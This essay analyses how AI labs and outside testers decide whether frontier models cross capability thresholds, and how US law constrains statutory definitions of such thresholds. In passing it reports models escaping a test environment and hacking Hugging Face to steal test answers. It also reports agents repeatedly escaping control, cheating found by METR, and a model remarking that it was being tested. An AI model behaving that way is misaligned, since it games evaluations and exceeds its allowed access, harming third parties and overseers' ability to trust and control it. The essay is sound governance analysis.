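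Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI cited "improved long-horizon autonomy" among its reasons for rating the model High for cybersecurity. A model can improve without crossing a threshold, but OpenAI had not set one for autonomy, so nobody could say how far short the model fell.

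OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but for autonomy it cited the lack of evidence so far that the model had the ability. Under the cybersecurity standard, it would probably have had to apply the disputed safeguards for autonomy too, since it had no test good enough to rule out the ability.

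The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November the office sued OpenAI, but over a later event.

### An attack that did not settle the question

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Critics asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

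According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, a model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of this definition covered the attack by OpenAI’s models, because they had spent a weekend trying different approaches and had combined several unknown flaws.

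But Johnston conceded that OpenAI could dispute this. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the models had exploited the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. OpenAI, which had rated GPT-5.6 as High, did not answer Nolan's questions about the level.

If assessors can still disagree after a successful attack on a real company, better benchmarks alone would not have produced agreement. The attack weakened OpenAI's February argument as applied to its newer models, because these had reportedly operated independently for days, but it proved nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex.

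The state's lawsuit may avoid these questions. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. A court could decide whether OpenAI monitored its tests as it had claimed without deciding whether any model was Critical. The state seeks $2,500 per violation of the unfair competition law from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

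A third dispute shows how much easier a specific promise is to check. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and committed to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the next three major releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra.

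OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but that framework has no rating for loss of control. The two sides can still argue about whether one framework can substitute for the other, but anyone can see from the system cards that the tiers are missing.

### Several testers, one model

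Complaints come from disputed cases, so they cannot show how often assessors disagree. A better check is to have different testers examine the same model independently. The testing of GPT-5.3-Codex comes close to this, because OpenAI published its own results alongside those of Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

OpenAI defines High as removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up cyber operations. It looked for three skills using three sets of tests: capture-the-flag puzzles from hacking competitions; CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications; and its own Cyber Range, a set of simulated attacks on whole networks. Passing all three sets was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. Irregular used different challenges and compared the model with two predecessors that OpenAI had not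 rated High.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range, scenarios passed | OpenAI | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | not given | 87% | 90% |
| Network attacks | Irregular | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | Irregular | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was a clear improvement over its predecessors on OpenAI's Cyber Range. On Irregular's challenges, however, GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well or better in every category, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. An assessor with only Irregular's results would have had little reason to put GPT-5.3-Codex in a higher class than its predecessors.

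Part of the difference comes from the scoring. OpenAI counted a Cyber Range scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, while Irregular reported average success rates. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass OpenAI's scenario about 81 percent of the time and score 10 percent under Irregular's method. One success may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but an attacker whom defenders will notice after the first failure needs a high average success rate. Both methods are reasonable, and an assessor cannot tell from the phrase "removes existing bottlenecks" which to use.

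Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding software but the older models in Irregular's own, so some of the differences may be due to the software.

OpenAI's own judgement may also have depended on a small margin. It said GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, the skill it associated with CVE-Bench. If that benchmark decided the matter, the cut-off was somewhere between 87 and 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models differed by about three attempts in 102, roughly the standard error on either score.

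The system card also hints at how far specialists differ. OpenAI paid red-teamers to find hacking content that its monitoring system should have blocked, and counted a report only if expert labellers agreed with it. It counted 132 of the 279 reports submitted. Some of the others may have failed for different reasons, such as duplication, but OpenAI warns that experts can disagree about borderline cases even when they use the same categories. These labellers judged single answers, which is much easier than judging what a model could help someone do.

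### Sixteen answers at Anthropic

Anthropic has had more trouble agreeing on abilities that no short test can capture. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold for automated research was still the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic surveyed its staff again. It reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools and supporting software.

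The first answers were less uniform. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quoting the system card, reports that 11 respondents thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely with three months of work, and two thought it already possible. If the last two groups are counted together, two respondents picked at random would have agreed only 54 percent of the time. Anthropic contacted all five respondents in those two groups and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

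Some of the five had given inconsistent answers, for instance that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic therefore had good reason to ask again, but it describes follow-up conversations only with people whose answers would have triggered stronger safeguards. If 20% of respondents misread the question, about two of the 11 who said no probably misread it too, and Anthropic would not have found them. Mowshowitz suspected that the follow-up reminded staff how important it was not to say yes.

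Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, called the approach "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy. He thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 30 percent, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, though few people would say that a 30 percent chance rules something out.

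Anthropic acknowledged its doubts, describing the model as being in a "gray zone" and saying it expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. Much of its disagreement with Barnett was therefore over what to do when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed. Barnett would treat a model as having crossed if the company cannot rule it out, while Anthropic relied on its best estimate.

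### What counts as substantial help?

The same release produced a milder dispute over biology. Anthropic's higher threshold at the time applied to models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4.6 did about twice as well as those who did not, but expert judges did not broadly consider any of their plans highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic decided the model was below the threshold. Mowshowitz accepted that decision but noted that some people would call doubled performance substantial.

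Suppose judges score plans out of 10, and a plan needs an 8 to have a realistic chance of working. A model that raises the average score from 2 to 4 has doubled performance without giving anyone a workable plan. An assessor who reads "substantially" as a ratio will say the model has crossed the threshold, but one who asks whether the danger has changed will say it has not. Mowshowitz's stronger complaint was that Anthropic still called its account of the danger preliminary, which left assessors with no agreed way to choose between these readings.

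Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold to focus on scarce specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz thought this a reasonable main scenario but worried that the definition now ignored other ways a model might help create a new weapon. A narrower definition probably makes agreement easier, because assessors have fewer possibilities to consider, but it can also lead them to agree that a dangerous model has not crossed the threshold.

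By November, Anthropic and Mowshowitz agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold, though Mowshowitz could not tell what result would have changed the verdict. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mowshowitz was working from Anthropic's published results, which can reveal bad reasoning to a second reader but not a badly run trial. The specialists who had used the previous model, Mythos 5.1, disagreed more, as the chemists' ratings showed.

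Mowshowitz's review of the risk report suggests another reason a company and a careful outsider might reach the same verdict. Mowshowitz takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model was plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, Mowshowitz would expect the company to act as though it had crossed. On this account, people agree because they judge the danger similarly, and the threshold's wording has little influence. That may produce sensible decisions, but it gives a regulator little to enforce against a company that judges the danger differently.

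### How much can outside reviewers see?

Independent reviewers could give a second opinion on whether a threshold has been crossed, but they often have too little time to form one. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, while the EU Code suggests 20. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have enough time for a formal assessment because the model kept remarking that it was being tested. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

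Reviewers also depend on the company for information. METR, the research group that measures time horizons, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that its measurements were not misleading, but a reviewer who relies on such answers is partly repeating the company's view. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and according to Xinhua the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

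METR has sometimes been no more alarmed than the companies. Its doubts about the staff's productivity estimates and its tests of Mythos 5.1 both support Anthropic's view that its models had not yet replaced its researchers. But the outside critics thought Anthropic was too relaxed about the survey for Opus 4.6.

### Is the problem the wording or the science?

Some disputes over thresholds would remain even if testers could measure every ability perfectly. A perfect test would show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but people could still argue about whether the framework required the safeguards for a model without it. Johnston's question about severity levels would become easier to answer, but only after someone had decided what "all" meant. Much of the problem in these two cases was the wording, which OpenAI could have fixed easily.

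The larger problem with Anthropic's research threshold was measurement. The definition was fairly concrete, since everyone at the company knows what an entry-level researcher does, but Anthropic had no test long enough to show whether a model could do that work. Perfect measurement would have removed the need for a survey and resolved Barnett's objection about what to do when in doubt.

Such tests are expensive to build. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that human contractors mostly needed eight hours or less for the tasks behind its original time horizon, so METR had to build longer ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. It estimates that having two people attempt each one, to establish how humans perform, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.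 That excludes the cost of writing the tasks, and a threshold about replacing a researcher would need tasks lasting weeks.

Even when assessors agree on what a threshold means, different measures can give different results for the same model. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased model, Model 2. On the company's version of the capability index, it was only about 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimated was roughly a month's progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A regulator using the index would have seen an ordinary step, while one using the research test would have seen a jump. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic had built the model for internal work without a full range of general skills, which would explain both results.

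### Would a fixed score have settled it?

Supporters of named tests could cite these disputes as evidence for their view. In February, nobody disputed that OpenAI should treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, for which the company had three tests with cut-offs. The dispute was about autonomy, for which OpenAI had neither a robust test nor a threshold.

Defenders of open wording reply that a fixed score only hides the disagreement, because the drafter settles it by choosing the test. Irregular's results support them. A law that named OpenAI's three tests would have put GPT-5.3-Codex above the threshold and GPT-5.2-Codex below it. A law that set the threshold at any positive score on CyScenarioBench would have exempted GPT-5.3-Codex. Assessors would have agreed with each other under either law, but the two laws would have classified GPT-5.3-Codex differently.

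Opus 4.6 is a harder case for both sides, because Anthropic had scores to compare it with. On one task, the model sped up low-level computer code 427-fold, well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. On a set of 45 difficult software tasks, it averaged 21.24, just below the 50 percent mark of 22.5. The model would have crossed the threshold if passing one test were enough, but not if it had to pass every test.

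The model achieved the 427-fold improvement in an experimental setup that more than doubled its result in Anthropic's standard setup. The standard result was therefore less than 214-fold, which is below the threshold. Under a rule that specified only the test and the score, assessors would have been left to argue over which setup counted.

Still, fixed scores would have prevented some of these problems. Anthropic would have had no respondents to ask whether they had understood the question, and a published protocol would have specified in advance which setup counted. But the rule might have required stronger safeguards for a model that even a critic like Mowshowitz considered below the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how bad it would be to miss a model that had crossed the threshold.

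A drafter who defines a threshold by capability can remove some disagreement without naming a benchmark by stating who bears the burden of proof. For example, the text could presume that a model has crossed the threshold unless the developer can show otherwise. That rule would have decided the question of autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex, and probably the research threshold for Opus 4.6, against the companies. The drafter could also test the wording beforehand with Diver's method of giving hypothetical cases to the people a rule addresses. If OpenAI had asked twenty outside evaluators whether a model with High cyber capability but no proven autonomy needed the extra safeguards, it would probably have discovered the ambiguity before the Midas Project did.

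## What US constitutional and administrative law allows

When OpenAI called part of its framework ambiguous, the dispute was over what the company had promised. Ambiguity in a statute can be a bigger problem for a government, because a US court may refuse to enforce a law that is too vague. A court may also strike down a clear threshold because the wrong body set it.

Suppose a legislature wants extra security for dangerous AI models and is considering three clauses:

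- The score clause covers any model that answers at least 60 percent of a named virology question set correctly.
- The capability clause covers any model that can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.
- The common-benchmarks clause, adapted from the 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, covers any model that performs as well as the leading models of 2024 on "benchmarks commonly used" to assess such models.

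No American court seems to have ruled on clauses like these. The best guides are decisions about other subjects and a few early challenges to AI laws.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

A law is void for vagueness if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The standard comes from a 1926 Supreme Court case, and a federal judge applied it to a Texas law on app stores, according to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025).

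The Supreme Court gave two reasons for the vagueness doctrine in FCC v. Fox (2012). People need to know what the law requires of them, and officials need enough guidance to avoid enforcing it arbitrarily. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had decided in 2004 that even a fleeting expletive could be indecent, then applied that view to programmes aired earlier. The Court set aside the findings because the broadcasters had no warning.

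An AI regulator could make the same mistake under the capability clause if it accepted question sets as evidence for two years, then switched to laboratory trials and fined a developer over a model released under the old practice. The developer could cite *Fox*. The regulator could avoid the problem by applying the new test only to models released after the change.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation. In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes argued that nobody could tell which items this covered. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the law before acting and can often ask officials what it means. It also said that vagueness matters less when the penalties are civil, and that requiring proof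 that the violator acted knowingly can make a vague law fairer. But the test is stricter for laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech.

Frontier developers are about as well placed as any business to ask what a law means, and the penalties in SB 53 are civil, so a duty to guard a model against theft should get the lenient test. A duty to publish information might not, because under American law, as Lawfare explains, compelling a company to publish information regulates its speech. The same capability clause could therefore be safe as a trigger for security duties but more open to legal challenge as a trigger for disclosure duties.

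### Words that were too vague

The closest warning for the capability clause is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit kept a block on several provisions of a California children's privacy law because they did not clearly define the conduct they prohibited. One provision barred businesses from using a child's data in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.

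Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* reports that the court thought the range of possible harms was vast, from financial exploitation to lost sleep and hurt feelings. The law also used the phrase "best interests" of a child, which California argued family courts apply every day. The judges answered that a family court has a detailed record about one child, while a website would have to apply the phrase to millions of children.

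"Serious help" is about as loose as "materially detrimental", but the capability clause is less open to a vagueness challenge for two reasons. It names one harm, a biological weapon, which hardly anyone would confuse with a lesser one. An assessor applying it also has a record on a single model, often hundreds of pages long, so the judgment is closer to a custody decision than to a website's guess about its visitors. The clause would probably survive as a trigger for security duties, though the developer of a borderline model could still argue that it had to guess whether the clause applied.

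A knowledge requirement helps less than Hoffman Estates might suggest. The California provision had one and still failed. So did part of the Texas app store law, which held developers liable for "knowingly misrepresenting" age ratings without saying how to assign a rating, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025). A developer cannot knowingly misstate an undefined rating, and if "serious help" had no definite meaning, adding "knowingly" would not give it one.

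The same judge faulted Texas for requiring notice of "material changes" to an app without defining the term. SB 53 likewise requires a developer to republish its framework after a "material" modification, so that wording could face a similar challenge.

A law with no knowledge requirement is at even greater legal risk. *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ban on social media practices that "evoke any addiction" in a minor. A platform would have been liable if a practice had that effect on a single child, even if the platform could not have discovered it through reasonable care. The judge contrasted the ban with another Arkansas law that required negligence, and held the ban void for vagueness. An AI law that punished a developer whenever any novice got serious help from its model would have the same flaw, but a law that punished a developer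 for ignoring its own test results would not.

### Challenges to AI laws so far

Among the challenges described here, the only ruling on whether an AI law is vague favoured the state. xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The company argued, among other things, that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics was open-ended.

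In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block California's AI model training disclosure law, which xAI had challenged. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the decision at length. Bernal accepted that the phrase "high-level summary" was not very clear alone, but noted that the law follows it with a list of twelve topics. He reasoned that the list did not have to be complete, since a law with no list at all can be clear enough. He also noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

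The ruling was preliminary and rested partly on how little xAI had said about its own data. Bernal left open the possibility of a different result on fuller evidence. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling on November 18, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The reasoning suggests that a drafter could easily fix the capability clause by adding examples after "serious help", such as finding out why a laboratory procedure failed or planning how to obtain materials. The drafter would not need to foresee every kind of help, and a doubtful case would not necessarily invalidate the clause. xAI complained that it could not tell whether the law covered systems licensed from others, but the judge declined to consider this because xAI had not said that it had any such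 systems.

Developers can, however, bring such cases before any enforcement. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the court heard xAI's case because the company had posted a brief disclosure and clearly did not want to say more, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. A company whose next model might cross a threshold could probably sue in the same way.

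xAI also attacked Colorado's original AI Act as vague. Its complaint said the law failed to define "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" adequately, and that this invited arbitrary enforcement by the attorney general, as Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports. No court decided the question. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement in April 2026 at the joint request of xAI, the US Justice Department and the state's attorney general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The legislature then replaced the law, which may have left EPIC's prediction to come true that some or all of the claims would become moot. LawFuel says the suspension covers the replacement too.

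The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have an unusual defence against vagueness claims because the largest developers they cover write their own capability thresholds. A company can hardly claim it had no notice of a threshold it wrote. This may be an overlooked advantage of letting companies define the tiers.

### Applying the doctrine to a score

The score clause is the least likely of the three to fail for lack of fair notice, provided the text also specifies the test protocol. Without a specified protocol, the same model could score 55 or 65 depending on how the developer ran the test.

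A law that relies on a benchmark with secret questions is not necessarily vague. To avoid punishing a developer that could not have known it was covered, the statute could start the duty only after the testing body tells the developer its score. The developer would still have trouble planning, but it would not have to guess what the law required on any given day.

The common-benchmarks clause is less definite than it looks because it does not say what to do when scores conflict. Judge Bernal's reliance on industry usage would help a state defend "commonly used", since developers announce new models with much the same list of scores. But in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-72B beat GPT-4o on two benchmarks and lost on the other two. If GPT-4o were the reference, officials could reasonably disagree about whether the clause covers Qwen2.5-72B. A court might still uphold the clause for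 models far above or below the reference, but the developer of a model near it would have a good argument that the clause allows arbitrary enforcement.

### Who may set the threshold

Under the US Constitution only Congress can make federal law, yet agencies write thousands of binding rules. The Supreme Court allows this if Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is easy to pass. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Court once accepted an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable", and that it has struck down statutes for failing the test only twice, both times in 1935.

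In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in details. The Court could have moved toward that test in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Congress had told the FCC to collect enough money from telephone companies to subsidize service for groups such as rural households and schools, but had set no maximum. The challengers argued that a power to raise money needed a numerical limit. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the statute required "sufficient" funding, which barred the FCC from collecting either too little or too much.

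The decision supports the capability clause. If Congress can authorize the collection of billions of dollars without setting a number, it can probably tell an agency to regulate models that give serious help with biological weapons and let the agency choose the tests and scores. Courts expect more guidance from Congress when the power it delegates is greater, so a licensing scheme for the whole AI industry would need more detail than a reporting duty for a few firms.

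Courts are much warier when a private body holds the power. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners agree on hours and wages that would bind everyone else. It objected especially that the law gave some businesses power over their competitors. In 1940, the Court upheld a scheme in which private coal boards proposed prices and a government commission approved or rejected them.

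Consumers' Research raised this issue too, because the FCC relies on a private non-profit to estimate how much money the subsidies will need. The Court was satisfied that the FCC remained in charge. The FCC's rules let the estimates take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days, which suggests that an official's silence can sometimes count as approval.

The score clause therefore raises no delegation problem if it names a fixed edition of the test, because the legislature has then adopted every question itself. A clause that adopts whatever edition a private group has most recently published is riskier, especially if AI developers sit on the group's committee, because they would then have the kind of power over competitors that the Court condemned in the coal case. Adding a waiting period and a regulator's veto, as Congress did for toys, should make the arrangement similar to the one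 the Court has just accepted.

The common-benchmarks clause has a milder form of the same weakness. Nobody appoints a committee, but developers decide which benchmarks are common by choosing which scores to advertise. A few leading firms could stop reporting a test on which their models did very well.

### A motor that may not be small

An agency with valid power over a subject may still lack the power to define it. The law on this has changed, as an example from outside AI shows.

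Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and briefly defined the term. In 2010 the department specified that the term covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small.

In *National Electrical Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (4th Cir. 2011), the statutory definition referred to MG1-1987, one of the association's technical standards. According to a summary of the decision, the department argued that the document informed the meaning of the defined term but did not settle the horsepower limits. So even a reference to a specific edition of a detailed outside document left room for a lawsuit. A statute that named a benchmark without addressing elicitation could lead to a similar dispute.

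The Fourth Circuit decided the case under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Under that doctrine, if a statute was ambiguous, a judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if another reading seemed better. The court found the definition ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule.

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts had cited Chevron more than 18,000 times by June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled it in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to accept it.

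If the motor case came up for the first time today, the court would compare the two definitions and choose the better one. A judge who found both reasonable but thought the association's slightly stronger would have upheld the rule in 2011 but would have to reject it now. The department could argue that Congress implicitly gave it the power to define the motors by telling it to regulate them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this argument would probably be less likely to work than the Chevron argument was.

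The old ruling is fairly secure. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that a court needs some special justification, beyond the overruling of Chevron, to reopen a decision of this kind. Courts in other parts of the country were never bound by the ruling, so they could decide differently about the same rule.

### Express and implied power to define

A case about a Labor Department rule shows how much now depends on the wording of the statute. The rule limited how much supporting work employers could give to staff on the lower wage for tipped workers. A trial court upheld it under Chevron, but the appeals court vacated it after Loper Bright, as the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) describes. The statute did not ask the department to define the phrase on which the rule depended.

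Weeks later the same appeals court upheld another of the department's rules in Mayfield v. Department of Labor. The rule required executives and professionals to earn a minimum salary before an employer could treat them as exempt from overtime pay. Here Congress had expressly directed the department by statute to define and delimit those categories. The salary was a measurable stand-in for a kind of job that Congress had described in words, much as a benchmark score would stand in for a capability.

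Even an express power has limits. In November 2024 a federal judge in Texas threw out a later increase in the minimum salary, finding it so high that an employee's exemption depended largely on pay instead of the job duties Congress cared about. An AI regulator with an express power to define "serious help" could presumably adopt a score as evidence of it, but might lose in court if many models that gave no such help also reached that score.

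Without such a power, a federal law with the common-benchmarks clause would be very vulnerable to legal challenge. Developers would want to know how much training compute is now needed to match the models of 2024, and an agency would naturally publish a figure each year. A developer just above that figure could argue that Congress never authorized the agency to publish one. The developer might not win, but the agency might regulate more cautiously to avoid being sued.

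The statute must also give the agency broad enough authority. If Congress let the agency update only the compute threshold, the agency could not switch to capability tests when more efficient training made compute a poor guide to capability.

Loper Bright concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still defer considerably to agencies' factual findings. Suppose an agency says that "serious help" means doubling a novice's chance of success, and then finds that a certain model doubles it. Unless the statute lets the agency define the phrase, a judge will decide independently whether doubling is the right reading. The judge will be much more reluctant to second-guess the trial that measured the effect. An agency enforcing the capability clause therefore keeps most of its advantage in court on factual questions, where its expertise is greatest.

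Lower courts are still working out the details of the framework, which the Center for Progressive Reform (2026) finds more complicated in practice than the basic rule suggests. Recasting Regulations' *Loper's Impact on the NLRB and Furnace Regs* (2025) reports that judges on one federal appeals court have split over how to apply the framework to furnace standards.

### Major questions

Even an express grant of power may be too general to support a rule with major consequences. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide emissions from power plants.

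*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the hypothetical example of a federal licensing law that tells the Commerce Department to define and update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold when a new kind of system reaches the frontier with little compute. A sceptical court could say that Congress had approved objective technical criteria but had never clearly approved licences based on a judgement of what a system can do.

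The common-benchmarks clause and the score clause would both invite this objection if an agency stretched them to cover a danger Congress had not named. The capability clause is safer, because Congress would have named the danger and the agency would only choose how to measure it. Congress could reduce the risk further by expressly allowing the agency to rely on benchmarks, trials and expert judgement, so that switching between them could not look like a new policy.

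### State law is different

California, New York and Illinois have written the main binding rules on frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, so these federal doctrines matter less for the laws now in force. The ban on vague laws applies to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, but the intelligible principle test, Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine govern Congress and federal agencies. Each state has its own constitution and rules about what a legislature may delegate.

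California's courts are fairly permissive about laws that rely on outside measures. In Kugler v. Yocum (1968), the state's Supreme Court considered a proposal to pay one city's firefighters at least the average paid by the city and county of Los Angeles. The court allowed it even though Los Angeles could then raise the other city's wage bill, partly because Los Angeles had its own reasons to keep wages reasonable. By that logic, a California statute could refer to a benchmark that researchers maintain for their own purposes. The argument would weaken if the maintainers knew that their choices set legal duties, or if a developer paid for their work.

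Texas is stricter about delegating power to private bodies. In 1997 its Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for eradicating boll weevils. The court listed eight questions for judging such delegations, including whether a state agency can review the private body's actions, whether the people affected have a voice in it, and whether it has a financial interest. A law that bound every developer in Texas to an industry consortium's latest benchmark would do badly on several of them. The state's present AI law is less open to this challenge, since it cites a federal agency's guidance only as one way to establish a defence.

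New York has a doctrine similar to the major questions doctrine. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), its highest court struck down a health agency's smoking rules because the agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature, which had repeatedly failed to agree on one. If the new office that can write rules under the RAISE Act used a rule to bring back the distilled models that the legislature removed in 2026, a developer could argue that the office had overruled the legislature, even if the rule was sensible.

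State courts also differ on deference to agencies. California judges already interpreted statutes independently and gave an agency's view whatever weight the circumstances justified, so a rule like Loper Bright's would have changed little there. New York courts have traditionally deferred to an agency's rational interpretation when it draws on the agency's special expertise, and they might defer on the meaning of a dangerous capability.

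SB 53 avoids many of these questions because California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, so the legislature cannot be accused of delegating its power. But the legislature must pass a new statute whenever the definitions stop working.

### Drafting between the doctrines

| | Score clause | Capability clause | Common-benchmarks clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Safest, if the text fixes the protocol | Probably safe for security duties, especially with examples | Weak near the reference level |
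| Delegation | No problem for a fixed edition, serious for a private body's future editions | Probably safe if a public agency chooses the tests | Some risk, because developers decide what is common |
| An agency's power to update | Needs an express power to replace the test | Needs an express power to define the words | Needs an express power to set yearly figures |

The score clause is better protected against a vagueness challenge because it is precise, but that precision stops being useful when models outgrow the test. A legislature could let the benchmark's maintainer replace the questions, but this raises the private delegation problem. It could instead let an agency replace them, but it must grant that power expressly and broadly enough to satisfy Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine. A very broad grant makes the statute itself less specific, and a court with a stricter view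 of delegation might object to that.

The most defensible federal text would probably combine the first two clauses. Congress would describe the capability, with examples, and expressly direct an agency to define "serious help" and to designate the tests and scores that count as evidence of it. The agency could adopt a private group's benchmark, but it would have to decide separately whether to adopt each new edition. New tests would apply only to models released at least some months after the agency announced the tests.

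That arrangement would still be slow unless Congress also changed the procedure. A White House office reviews economically significant federal rules, which typically adds several months to the time needed for public comments. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that Congress can shorten or waive both steps by statute, and that an agency can skip the usual notice for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. A regulator that had to show good cause every time a benchmark saturated would risk a lawsuit over each update, so a short comment period set by statute seems better.
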